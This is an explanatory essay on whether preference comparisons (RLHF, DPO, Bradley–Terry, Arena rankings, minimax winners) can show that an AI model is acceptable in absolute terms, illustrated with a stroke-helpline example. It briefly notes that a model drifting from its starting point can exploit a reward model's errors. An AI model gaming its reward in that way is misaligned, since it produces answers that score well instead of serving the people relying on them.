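# Relative and absolute standards for judging whether an AI system is aligned

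## What is the difference between a relative and an absolute standard?

An AI system is aligned, in the usual loose sense, when it behaves as the people it serves or affects would want. Hardly anyone expects perfect behaviour, so anyone who calls a system aligned must be judging it by some standard, either relative or absolute. A system meets a relative standard by doing at least as well as the alternatives it is compared with. It meets an absolute standard by reaching a fixed level, regardless of how well the alternatives do.

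The distinction matters for AI because developers train and rank language models, the systems behind chatbots, largely by having someone compare two answers and pick the better one. But a hospital or a regulator usually wants to know whether the answers are good enough to rely on.

Educators have long called relative standards norm-referenced and absolute standards criterion-referenced. George, Haque and Oyebode (2006), in *Standard setting*, applied one of each to a 50-question psychiatry exam taken by 78 medical students in Birmingham. For the relative standard, they computed the average score, leaving out the extreme 5 per cent, and set the pass mark one standard deviation below it. For the absolute standard, seven psychiatrists estimated how likely a barely competent student was to get each question right, and the average of their estimates became the pass mark. All 78 students passed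 by the absolute standard, but 12 failed by the relative one because their scores were low compared with their classmates' scores.

The absolute standard can also fail more candidates than the relative one. George and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of the same two methods in which the absolute standard failed 56.5 per cent of candidates and the relative standard failed 10.1 per cent. Most of those who fell short of the judges' absolute standard still did well enough compared with their classmates to pass the relative one. This is the pattern that causes concern about AI systems.

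An absolute standard stays fixed whether the other candidates do better or worse, but it still depends on human judgement. The seven psychiatrists chose where to draw their line, and another panel might have drawn it elsewhere. A relative pass mark adjusts automatically when an exam turns out harder than intended, but it guarantees that some students fail however well they do. *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, a study of clinical skills exams, used only absolute methods because a relative pass mark does not fit the goal of having every learner end up competent.

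### A helpline with three bad answers

Suppose a health helpline uses an AI assistant, and a caller asks, "My father's face has drooped on one side and he is slurring his words. What should I do?" These are classic signs of a stroke, and the right advice is to call an ambulance at once.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that determines how a system responds to each input. Here there is only one question to answer, so a policy is a choice of advice. The helpline has three policies to choose from. These form the comparison class, the set of policies or responses against which each one is judged. Utility measures how good an outcome is for someone, in this case the caller's father, on a scale from 0 to 1. The acceptability threshold is the lowest utility that counts as good enough, which the helpline has set at 0.6.

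| Policy | Advice to the caller | Utility | Relative standard | Absolute standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | He is probably tired; let him rest | 0.10 | fails | fails |
| B | Ring the family doctor next week if it has not cleared up | 0.20 | fails | fails |
| C | Take him to the family doctor tomorrow | 0.30 | passes | fails |

Policy C passes the relative test because it does at least as well as every other policy in the class, but it still fails the absolute test because it reaches only half the threshold.

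The two standards respond differently to a change in the class. If the helpline acquires a policy D, "call an ambulance now", with a utility of 0.90, then C fails the relative test as well, although its advice and its utility of 0.30 have not changed. It still fails the absolute test. A relative verdict therefore means little unless the reader knows which alternatives were in the class.

### How language models learn from comparisons

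The standard method for training models on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but its answers may still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. Developers then train it to imitate good answers that people have written. But good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is seldom one correct reply. So in the next stage people compare answers instead of writing them.

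In one example from Liu and colleagues, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. An annotator picks one of the two answers, and the record holds the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some early interfaces let annotators mark how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale, but developers reduced this to a simple choice before training. Lambert also reports that in most of the popular datasets for the newer training methods, a strong model picks the preferred answer instead of a person.

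Developers can use these choices in two ways. The older way is to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a single score, so that preferred answers score above rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because if it drifts too far it can exploit the reward model's errors. The newer way, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model without a separate reward model. It makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, with the starting model as the baseline. Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 are among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

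Neither method requires a good answer anywhere in the data. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, and that the model can still learn from the labels when every answer is wrong. If the helpline's annotators see only the advice of A, B and C, careful ones will mostly prefer C. A reward model trained on their choices will score C highest, and the assistant will learn to tell stroke patients to see their family doctor tomorrow.

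### From choices to scores

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the quality of two answers affects the choice between them. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their utilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who called the scores "playing strengths", and to the 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry that gave it its name. For two responses x and y with utilities u(x) and u(y), the formula is

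P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (u(x) − u(y))))

Equal utilities give each response a chance of one half, and the better response gains as the gap widens. The parameter β, known as the temperature, controls how quickly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, who also let utility run from 0 to 1, illustrate the model with β = 5. At that value a gap of 0.10, such as the one between C and B, gives the better answer a 62 per cent chance of winning. With β near zero the choice is close to a coin toss, and with a very large β the better answer almost always wins. (The name is unfortunate, since a higher β means less randomness. Many papers on RLHF and DPO also use the letter β for something different, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.)

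The formula uses only the difference u(x) − u(y), so adding 0.60 to the utility of each helpline policy would raise A, B and C to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 without changing any winning probability. C would still beat B 62 per cent of the time. All three policies would now be acceptable, but nobody could tell from votes among them, however many there were, which of the two situations the helpline was in.

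Liu and colleagues note that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, proves the slightly stronger result that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. A reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and it may differ between a question about strokes and one about sunburn. Zhao concludes that developers should not read the raw score as an absolute utility, and should check a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

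### What a win rate measures

Developers often report the result of preference training as a win rate, the share of comparisons that a policy wins against a given opponent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the policy's response to the opponent's, averaged over prompts and both policies' responses. A policy wins if that average is at least one half. Preferences can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then there may be no single response that beats all the others. Munos and colleagues therefore look for a minimax winner, a policy that no policy in the comparison class beats on average.

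A win rate depends on both the policy and its opponent. With β = 5, policy C wins about 68 per cent of the time against an opponent that gives A's and B's advice equally often, but about 5 per cent of the time against D, which calls an ambulance.

Choosing a better statistic can only partly get round this. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that if an evaluation uses preference data alone, respects people's preferences, and weights each response by how often the model produces it, then it must be a form of win rate against some chosen opponent. An absolute verdict therefore requires further information or a further assumption.

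The best-known public ranking of language models works the same way. On the website Arena, visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, and the site estimates the models' relative strengths from the votes. Arena's *FAQ* names Bradley–Terry as the rating system. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published under Arena's earlier name, LMArena, explains that only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change nothing of substance. To make scores comparable over time, LMArena fixed the score of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and placed every other model relative to it. Voters can also answer that both responses are bad, which is a rough absolute judgement within a relative procedure.

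### Best, nearly best and good enough

People who discuss whether a model is aligned often treat three separate questions as one: which policy is best, how far a given policy falls short of the best, and whether that policy is good enough.

In the helpline's original class, C is the best policy, so its shortfall from the best available choice, which decision theorists call regret, is zero, but it is still not good enough. If a helpline's policies instead had utilities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the policy at 0.70 would be the worst of the three, with a regret of 0.20, but its advice would still be acceptable. The twelve Birmingham students who failed only the relative standard were in a similar position.

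Comparison data help with some of these questions more than others. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and there are enough votes, the data determine the ranking. They also determine the size of each gap if β is known. For example, a 62 per cent win rate at β = 5 corresponds to a gap of 0.10. In practice nobody knows β independently, and the votes alone cannot distinguish a large gap assessed by noisy judges from a small gap assessed by precise ones. The votes still provide information about shortfall within the class, but they do not show whether the whole class is high or low on the scale, so they cannot settle the disputed question of whether its winner is good enough.

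A study of exam marking shows why the dispute is hard to settle. In *Assessing the assessors*, Hasan and Jones (2024) recorded nine examiners at a British dental school thinking aloud as they marked essays. All nine ranked the essays against one another, even though they had a marking guide and grade descriptions. Hasan and Jones attribute this to ranking being easier than measuring work against a fixed standard. Supporters of relative standards likewise argue that comparison is easier, since people can say which of two answers is better when they cannot say how good either one is. They add that if no available policy is better than a given one, nobody has a better choice to make. Supporters of absolute standards reply, as Hasan and Jones do about dentists, that somebody always comes top, even in a year when no candidate is safe to treat patients.

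## What does a guarantee of never losing to an alternative promise?

A minimax winner is a policy that no other policy in its class beats on average. It formalizes the argument that there is no better choice than an unbeaten policy. A minimax winner always exists, even when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and researchers have recently built a family of training methods for language models around it. The guarantee holds, but it is narrower than "never loses" suggests.

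### A game with votes as payoffs

Suppose two policies answer the same question and a randomly chosen judge picks the better answer. The preference margin of the first policy over the second is the probability that it wins minus the probability that it loses. A margin of 0.2 means it wins 60 per cent of the time and loses 40 per cent. Write M(x, y) for the margin of x over y. Swapping the two policies flips the sign, so M(y, x) = −M(x, y), and a policy's margin over itself is zero.

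Now let two players each choose a policy without seeing the other's choice. The first player gains M(x, y) and the second loses the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum. It is also symmetric, since both players have the same options and the same payoffs. The players may randomise: if p and q are random mixtures of policies, M(p, q) is the average margin between a draw from p and a draw from q. A cautious first player works out how each p would fare against the most damaging reply, and chooses the p whose worst result is best:

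p* = the mixture p that maximises the minimum, over all q, of M(p, q)

This p* is the minimax winner, and the margin it secures is the value of the game.

The game's value is always zero. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite zero-sum game, the most the first player can guarantee, v, equals the least to which the second player can limit the first. In a symmetric game, the most the second player can guarantee is also v, which means limiting the first player to −v. So v equals −v and must be zero. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) use this argument in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* to show that every table of margins has a minimax winner.

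Therefore, M(p*, q) is at least zero for every q. Judges prefer the winner's answer to any rival's at least half the time, if a tie counts as half a win. Checking a mixture against each single policy is enough to confirm that it is a minimax winner, because its margin against another mixture is an average of those results.

Sometimes one policy beats every other policy head to head. Voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner. It is then the only minimax winner, so there is no need to randomize among policies. In the helpline's original class, the advice to see the family doctor tomorrow is the Condorcet winner.

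### A cycle with numbers

In a different call from the stroke example, the caller cannot sleep, and A, B and C now stand for three possible answers. Judges prefer A to B by a margin of 0.2, B to C by 0.6, and C to A by 0.4. Whichever answer the helpline chooses, judges prefer another. The minimax winner gives A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6.

| Policy | Margin against A | Margin against B | Margin against C |
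|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Always B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always C | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| The mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the weighted average of the three above it. Against A, for instance, the mixture loses 1/3 × 0.2 when it draws B and gains 1/6 × 0.4 when it draws C, and these cancel. The same happens in the other columns, so no answer or combination of answers gains anything against the mixture. In a three-way cycle, each answer's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the weights of A, B and C here are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2.

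A population can produce a cycle even if each person in it is perfectly consistent. Take twelve people, of whom four rank the answers A, B, C, five rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Seven of the twelve prefer A to B, nine prefer B to C and eight prefer C to A. The margins are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, which is five-sixths of the figures in the table, and the winning mixture is the same. (The table's own margins add up to 1.2. Consistent people cannot push that sum above 1, so some of the judges behind the table must contradict themselves from one pair to the next.)

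Cycles tend to arise more often when there are more options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three options but only 59 per cent with fifty. It also cites evidence that most real elections have a Condorcet winner. A language model chooses among far more than fifty possible responses, so cycles may matter more there.

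The guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole, not to each answer it produces. One caller in six receives C, even though judges prefer B to C 80 per cent of the time. Brandl and colleagues think people may accept such lotteries for small, repeated decisions, like where coworkers should have lunch, but expect them to be highly controversial in a presidential election.

### Measuring a near miss

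Training rarely finds an exact minimax winner, so researchers need to measure how far a policy falls short of one. A policy's exploitability is the largest preference margin that any policy in the class can achieve against it. It is never negative, because a rival can always copy the policy and tie, and it is zero only for a minimax winner. In the sleep example, exploitability is 0.4 for always giving A, 0.2 for always giving B, and 0.6 for always giving C. Giving each answer a third of the time lowers it to 0.13, and the strongest rival is then always giving B. If a policy's exploitability is 0.02, no rival wins more than 51 per cent of the time.

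Many papers use the term "duality gap" instead. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) defines it as the highest win rate any rival achieves against the policy, minus the policy's lowest win rate against any rival. For a single policy, this equals its exploitability.

Because exploitability is a maximum over the whole class, testing a policy against a few rivals gives only a lower bound. For example, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a summarisation model trained towards the minimax winner won 59.8 per cent of comparisons with the same model trained by ordinary RLHF. The RLHF model's exploitability was therefore at least 0.196 by that judge's preferences. The result does not set an upper limit on the winning model's exploitability.

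### From elections to language models

The idea comes from voting theory, where it is usually called the maximal lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) traces it to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. Kreweras's version considers only which of two options has a majority, and would give each sleep answer a probability of one third. Fishburn's version also considers the size of the majority, and gives the mixture in the table. Three other groups rediscovered Kreweras's version in the 1990s.

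Brandl and colleagues gave a reason to choose Fishburn's rule over others, based on two consistency conditions. First, if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too. Second, adding variants of one option should not change the other options' chances, and the variants should divide their option's chance in the same proportions as if they were the only candidates. Fishburn's rule is the only random rule that meets both conditions, and no deterministic rule does. The original proof worked with shares of a population, and Brandl and Brandt have now proved the result for electorates with a finite number of voters. Both conditions concern how choices in different elections relate to each other, so Fishburn's rule meets them even when every candidate is terrible.

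Dudík and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning under the name "von Neumann winner". Their example was a search engine that shows a user results from two rankings and observes which ones the user prefers. They treated each policy as one option in a very large game and averaged the margins over users and queries. Their algorithms can handle very large sets of policies because the number of comparisons needed to find an approximate winner grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

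Munos and colleagues applied the minimax winner to language models. They first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a person prefers the first. The language model then responds to a prompt, a blend of its current and initial versions gives a rival response, and the reward is the estimated chance that a person prefers the language model's response. Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent cycles. Munos and colleagues imagine three groups of nearly equal size whose preferences together form a cycle over three responses. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, training on a reward model always produces one particular response, and if that group is slightly larger, it always produces another. The minimax winner gives each response a probability near one third in both cases.

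Playing two models against each other takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved that one model is enough, because two players that start out identical in a symmetric game and learn by the same rule make identical updates. In practice, the model produces several responses to a prompt, a judge compares each pair, and each response's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. The average of the model's policies over training then approaches a minimax winner.

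Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly extends the method rather than changing the promise. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues from voting theory that maximal lotteries are the right target for language models. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, train a model against a population of opponents, such as its own earlier versions. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to diffusion models, which generate images, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) improves how a model searches for informative comparisons while it learns.

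Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, address the problem that the guarantee depends on margins developers only estimate. If the true margin of A over B in the sleep example is −0.1 and not 0.2, B beats both other answers, and it beats the mixture that was unbeatable under the estimated margins by 0.15. Ahmed and colleagues look for the policy with the best win rate against the worst combination of rival and plausible margins. That policy is guaranteed at least this win rate for every set of margins within a chosen distance of the estimate. The guaranteed rate cannot exceed one half, since a rival can copy the policy, and it will often be lower. In their summarisation tests, outside language-model judges preferred the robust policy to one trained by Munos and colleagues' method in five of six configurations.

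### Christiano's case for being satisfied

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that such a guarantee is nearly all that anyone needs. He notes that scoring an action from 0 to 1 is difficult because the score depends on what else the system could have done, while comparing two actions feels much easier. A developer can train a system on comparisons alone by setting its actions against one another, and if training converges, it converges to the minimax winner. Christiano calls the minimax winner "the only possibly-sensible solution" when preferences are given as comparisons, but adds that it might still not be sensible.

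He thinks it usually is sensible because no action in the winner's support (the actions it takes with positive probability) has an alternative that reliably outperforms it. For any action x in the support and any alternative y, there is some plausible third action z against which x does better than y. He writes that this is "basically enough to make me happy with an AI's behavior", even if the comparisons record only which action is better and not by how much.

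The property follows from the equilibrium in three steps:

1. No action beats the winner, so M(y, p*) is at most zero for every y.
2. The winner's margin over itself is zero, and it is the weighted average of M(x, p*) over the actions x in the support. None of these can be positive, so all of them must be zero.
3. Every x in the support therefore does at least as well against p* as any y does. If y did better than x against every action in the support, it would also do better on average, which is impossible.

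In the sleep example, judges prefer C to A 70 per cent of the time, but C is not a reliable improvement on A, because A beats B and B beats C by a wide margin.

With ties, the property holds only in a weaker form, because the three steps show that x does at least as well as y against some z, but not that x does strictly better. Suppose x and y tie with each other, x beats w by 0.2, and y beats w by 0.8. Always choosing x is a minimax winner, since nothing beats it, yet y does as well as x against both x and y, and much better against w.

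Christiano's argument rules out one real failing, which is ignoring a reliably better action that was available, but only if that action is in the class. Suppose the helpline puts all its probability on one of its three original answers to the stroke call, the advice to see the family doctor tomorrow. Neither alternative outperforms that advice, so it passes his test.

### What the guarantee leaves open

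The guarantee does not fix a level of quality. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that the value of the game is always zero. This holds whether the class contains excellent answers or dangerous ones, and a minimax winner can be unacceptable on every prompt. If every policy in the class is mediocre, so is the one that the others cannot exploit, even though Wu and colleagues describe a well-aligned policy as "an optimal strategy that competing policies cannot exploit" and contrast this with mediocrity.

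Nor does it show what the class contains. Wu and colleagues consider only policies that can produce the same responses as the starting model. If the starting model would never tell a caller to ring for an ambulance, no rival that does so enters the game. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model narrows the promise further. From the definition in Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, it follows that

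P(π* beats π) ≥ 1/2 + τ · (d(π*) − d(π))

where π* is the winner of the penalised game, d measures a policy's drift and τ is the strength of the penalty. The winner holds its half against any rival that has drifted no further than it has. A rival that has drifted further may beat it.

Margins also don't measure how strongly each person prefers an answer. Suppose six people in ten gain 0.05 in utility from a blunt answer compared with a cautious one, and the other four lose 0.60. If everyone votes for the answer that gives them more utility, the blunt answer wins by a margin of 0.2 but lowers average utility by 0.21. Halpern and colleagues point out that when each person makes a single comparison, an indifferent population can look exactly like one split evenly between strong opposing views. They also report limits on how much this can lower average utility under the Bradley–Terry model.

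Averaging over prompts can hide failures on a few of them. Suppose a class contains two policies, and the first beats the second in 55 per cent of comparisons on 95 per cent of prompts, but in only 10 per cent on the remainder, which are all emergencies. The first policy's overall win rate is 52.75 per cent, so it is the minimax winner. If the class also included a policy that copied the first on ordinary prompts and the second in emergencies, that policy would beat the first. If the class contained every possible policy, the minimax winner would have to win at least half its comparisons on every prompt that ever comes up. Real classes are more limited, since a change to how a model handles emergencies may also change its other answers.

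A minimax winner can leave nearly half the population always getting the response it likes less. If 51 per cent of people prefer one of two responses and 49 per cent prefer the other, the minimax winner gives the majority's response every time. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a minimax winner never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. This fits their example, in which preferences form a cycle, but it doesn't hold when a narrow majority prefers one response.

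## Can a model that beats every alternative still be bad everywhere?

Yes, a model can win or tie every comparison on every prompt even when all of its answers fall below the acceptability threshold. Collecting more votes that only compare the candidates would not reveal this. The proof generalises the helpline example, in which adding 0.60 to every utility changed no winning probability.

### Raising every answer by the same amount

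Let u(x, y) be the utility of response y to prompt x. In a hypothetical second world, the utility of every response to x changes by the same amount c(x), so that u′(x, y) = u(x, y) + c(x). The amount can differ from prompt to prompt and can be negative.

1. For any two responses y and z to the same prompt, the constant cancels: u′(x, y) − u′(x, z) = u(x, y) − u(x, z).
2. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this difference, so y beats z with the same probability in both worlds.
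3. A preference margin is twice that probability minus one, so both worlds have the same table of margins. The minimax winner depends only on the table, so it is the same too.
4. Votes are random draws with these probabilities. Any given record of votes, however long, is therefore equally likely in both worlds.

Any procedure that uses only the votes to judge whether the winner is acceptable must return "acceptable" with the same probability, a, in both worlds. If we choose the constant so that the winner is above the threshold in one world and below it in the other, the procedure is wrong with probability 1 − a in the good world and a in the bad one. These probabilities add up to one, so in at least one world the procedure is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

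The argument works only if the utilities can shift far enough to put the winner below the threshold. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the best candidate is better than the worst by s, the winner's utility could be anything from s to 1, so we can't tell whether it is acceptable as long as s is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 and β = 5, a winner that beat the worst candidate more than 95 per cent of the time would have to be acceptable. But that conclusion depends on the value of β and the fact that no outcome has utility below zero, and neither comes from the votes.

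The proof still works when each person has their own utilities and votes by their own Bradley–Terry formula, as in Gölz and colleagues' model. Adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change that person's choices, so doing this for everyone doesn't change the population's win rates. The result therefore also covers populations whose preferences form a cycle.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a general test: data are guaranteed to settle a question only if every reward function that would produce the same data implies the same answer. Whether the winner is acceptable fails this test. The paper also proves that anything computed from the data keeps their ambiguity, so a developer cannot settle the question by training a larger reward model on the votes or turning them into a leaderboard.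 The problem remains in longer tasks, where people compare whole courses of action, because adding the same amount to the total reward of every course would not change their choices.

### Two calls with identical votes

Suppose an auditor receives the votes on two helpline calls, with the text of the answers removed. One is the stroke call, with the answers A, B and C. The other caller has mild sunburn, and all three answers are sensible. With β = 5, these are the chances that the answer in each row beats the answer in each column:

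| Answer | Against the first | Against the second | Against the third | Utility, stroke | Utility, sunburn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Third | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The third answer is the minimax winner on both calls. With a threshold of 0.6, every answer to the stroke call fails and every answer to the sunburn call passes. If 10,000 people compared the third answer with the first on either call, the auditor should expect about 7,311 to vote for the third.

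A doctor who read the answers would see the difference at once, but only by using knowledge of strokes and sunburn that the votes do not contain.

According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, Bradley–Terry utilities share a single unknown constant only if chains of comparisons connect all the items in both directions. Annotators normally compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own constant. The votes on a thousand prompts are therefore consistent with the winner being acceptable on all of them, none of them, or any subset.

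The quality of the candidates can vary widely in practice. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians compare answers from 13 language models in pairs and also score them from −2 to +2, with negative scores for unsafe, misleading or otherwise unacceptable content. In cases that involved reading an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, 89.9 per cent of 1,226 responses failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 0.5 per cent in endocrinology. The failure rates for individual models on ECG cases are lower, between 35 and 53 per cent, so the size of the problem depends on how one counts failures. A ranking by votes alone would still put some model first in ECG cases, just as it would in endocrinology.

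### What comparisons can still do

Comparisons can still help improve a model. Gölz and colleagues note that if people share one set of utilities and compare each pair many times, the votes are enough to pick the best response. Replacing A's advice with C's raises utility by 0.20 whether A started at 0.10 or 0.70. If the advice to call an ambulance is added to the class, a developer who trains on the votes will move the model towards it. Regret is also unchanged by the shift, because the best available utility moves by the same constant as every other.

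Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for many types of data. Most of the ambiguity they catalogue is harmless if the aim is only to find the best policy for the environment that the data came from. One exception is noiseless comparisons, which show which of two outcomes is better but not by how much. The size of the gap matters when choosing between policies whose outcomes are uncertain. Noisy Bradley–Terry votes are more informative, because the gap can be estimated from how often people prefer the worse outcome.

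There are three serious objections to treating the missing zero point as a problem.

### "Bad" only ever means worse than something

The proof assumes that the threshold for being bad stays the same when the candidates change. A critic may reply that no such threshold exists, because calling something bad always means comparing it with something else. The philosopher John Broome defends a view of this kind in *Goodness is reducible to betterness* (1993). He argues that anyone who knew which was better in every pair of alternatives would know everything about goodness. He contrasts goodness with width, which has an absolute zero, so "an electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower. But "it is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means only that forgetting it would have been worse. On this view, calling something good means that it is better than some obvious standard,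 which for an action or event is usually what would otherwise have happened.

Even if Broome is right, comparisons among the candidates are not enough, as his discussion of human lives shows. Suppose someone has ranked all lives from worst to best and wants to know which are good, in the sense that it is better for them to be lived than not. The ranking does not show where the zero between good and bad lives falls. Broome writes that to fix it "we have to go outside the ranking itself" and compare a world that contains the life with a world that does not. Knowing how much better one life is than another would not help either, since Broome counts amounts of betterness as part of the same comparative relation. Bradley–Terry utilities likewise give the size of each gap but no zero.

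The helpline needs an outside comparison too. Suppose that without the assistant both callers would reach a nurse whose advice has a utility of 0.60, and the helpline counts an answer as acceptable if it is at least as good as the nurse's. The threshold is now a comparison, as Broome's view requires, but with something outside the class. Against the nurse, C would win 18 per cent of votes on the stroke call and the best answer on the sunburn call would win 82 per cent, so the two calls no longer look identical. Broome's thesis is about all comparisons, so it is compatible with a proof that covers only comparisons among the candidates.

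The outside standard also has to be the right one, because beating a negligent nurse would show very little. Choosing it needs a separate argument, since people who agree about every ranking can still disagree about where the line between good and bad falls. Broome's theory of population, for example, includes a neutral level of wellbeing, at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. He sets it above the level at which a life is neutral for the person living it, while Bykvist (2007) argues that the two levels should be the same. Both positions have an unwelcome consequence. Broome's can make it better to add a few miserable lives than many mildly good ones, and Bykvist's can rank an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller, very happy one.

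Some evidence suggests that ordinary users judge AI by a moving standard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Chen and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people's standards rise as AI in general improves.

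This gives the objection some support, since "bad" on Arena seems to mean partly "worse than I have come to expect". It also shows that acceptability and ranking can diverge in real votes. In Chen and colleagues' model of a vote, a person rejects both answers when the better one falls short of a threshold, and raising that threshold has the same effect on rejections as making both answers worse. They could observe the change only because Arena has a button for rejecting both. Their data do not test the proof directly, because stricter voters also reject both answers in some comparisons where they would otherwise have picked a winner, which could have changed the winner's share of the decisive votes. For a helpline, though, what people have come to expect from chatbots is a poor standard, because a stroke patient needs an ambulance however bad last year's chatbots were.

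### The least bad answer is still the right one

Sometimes every option is bad. A doctor who has only three poor treatments should give the least poor one, and nobody should blame the doctor for it. Likewise, if the assistant can only tell the caller A, B or C, then C is the right choice, and calling it unacceptable does not help anyone choose.

This is correct as a judgement of an act, but certifying a system is a different decision. A developer can also leave the phones to human staff, restrict the assistant to questions it handles well, or wait for a better model, and none of these options is a response in the class. Suppose callers without the assistant would reach an average utility of 0.50, because some of them would ring for an ambulance anyway. Deploying the assistant then lowers the stroke caller's expected utility by 0.20, even though C is the best response it has. On the sunburn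 call, deployment would raise utility by 0.40. The votes are the same in both cases, so the developer cannot use them to decide whether to deploy.

Offering C may be right in a place where callers would otherwise get no help and end up at 0.05, because it would be an improvement. The developer still should not describe it as safe to rely on, because a caller who believes that may stop looking for an ambulance. People who read a certificate were not there when the developer compared the options, so it should make clear whether the model is good enough or only the best one available.

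A system can also reject individual answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model drafts N responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest, even if all N are unacceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. This is probably because each extra draft is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad one. They propose that the system return its best draft only if it clears a threshold, and otherwise pass the question to a person. This requires a reward model trained on data in which annotators could reject every response.

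The objection still holds when declining is not an option. If the assistant is already answering tonight's calls and no one can take over, it should give the least bad advice it has. A hospital that had to use one of the models in Elhassan and colleagues' study to read ECGs should pick the best of them. But a hospital with a cardiologist does not have to use any of them.

### A large enough class must contain something good

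The helpline's class contained only a few responses, but a language model chooses among a vast number of possible texts, including some that tell the caller to ring for an ambulance. If the class contains a good response, C is no longer the minimax winner, and the example doesn't seem to show that a winner can be bad.

The class that matters, however, is the set of policies that a developer can reach by training one pretrained model. Zhao derives the best policy under the usual penalty for drifting from that model, for a given reward r:

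π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / τ)

where π₀ is the starting model and τ is the strength of the penalty. Training under this objective only reweights what the starting model already does. Language models seldom give any text a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be so small that it makes no practical difference. Suppose the starting model nearly always gives C's advice and recommends an ambulance once in a billion answers, and the reward equals utility. With τ = 0.1, the advantage of 0.60 multiplies the odds of the ambulance advice by e⁶, or about 400, which brings it to four answers in ten million. With τ = 0.02 the factor is about ten trillion, and the trained model would nearly always recommend an ambulance.

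That second figure assumes training finds the best policy, but training can only reward responses the model actually produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by training models to produce a film quotation about a box of chocolates, rewarding only the exact words. A model that began by producing the quotation about 3.5 per cent of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that began at about 0.5 per cent never learned it, and neither did models that Clay and colleagues had first trained to avoid it.

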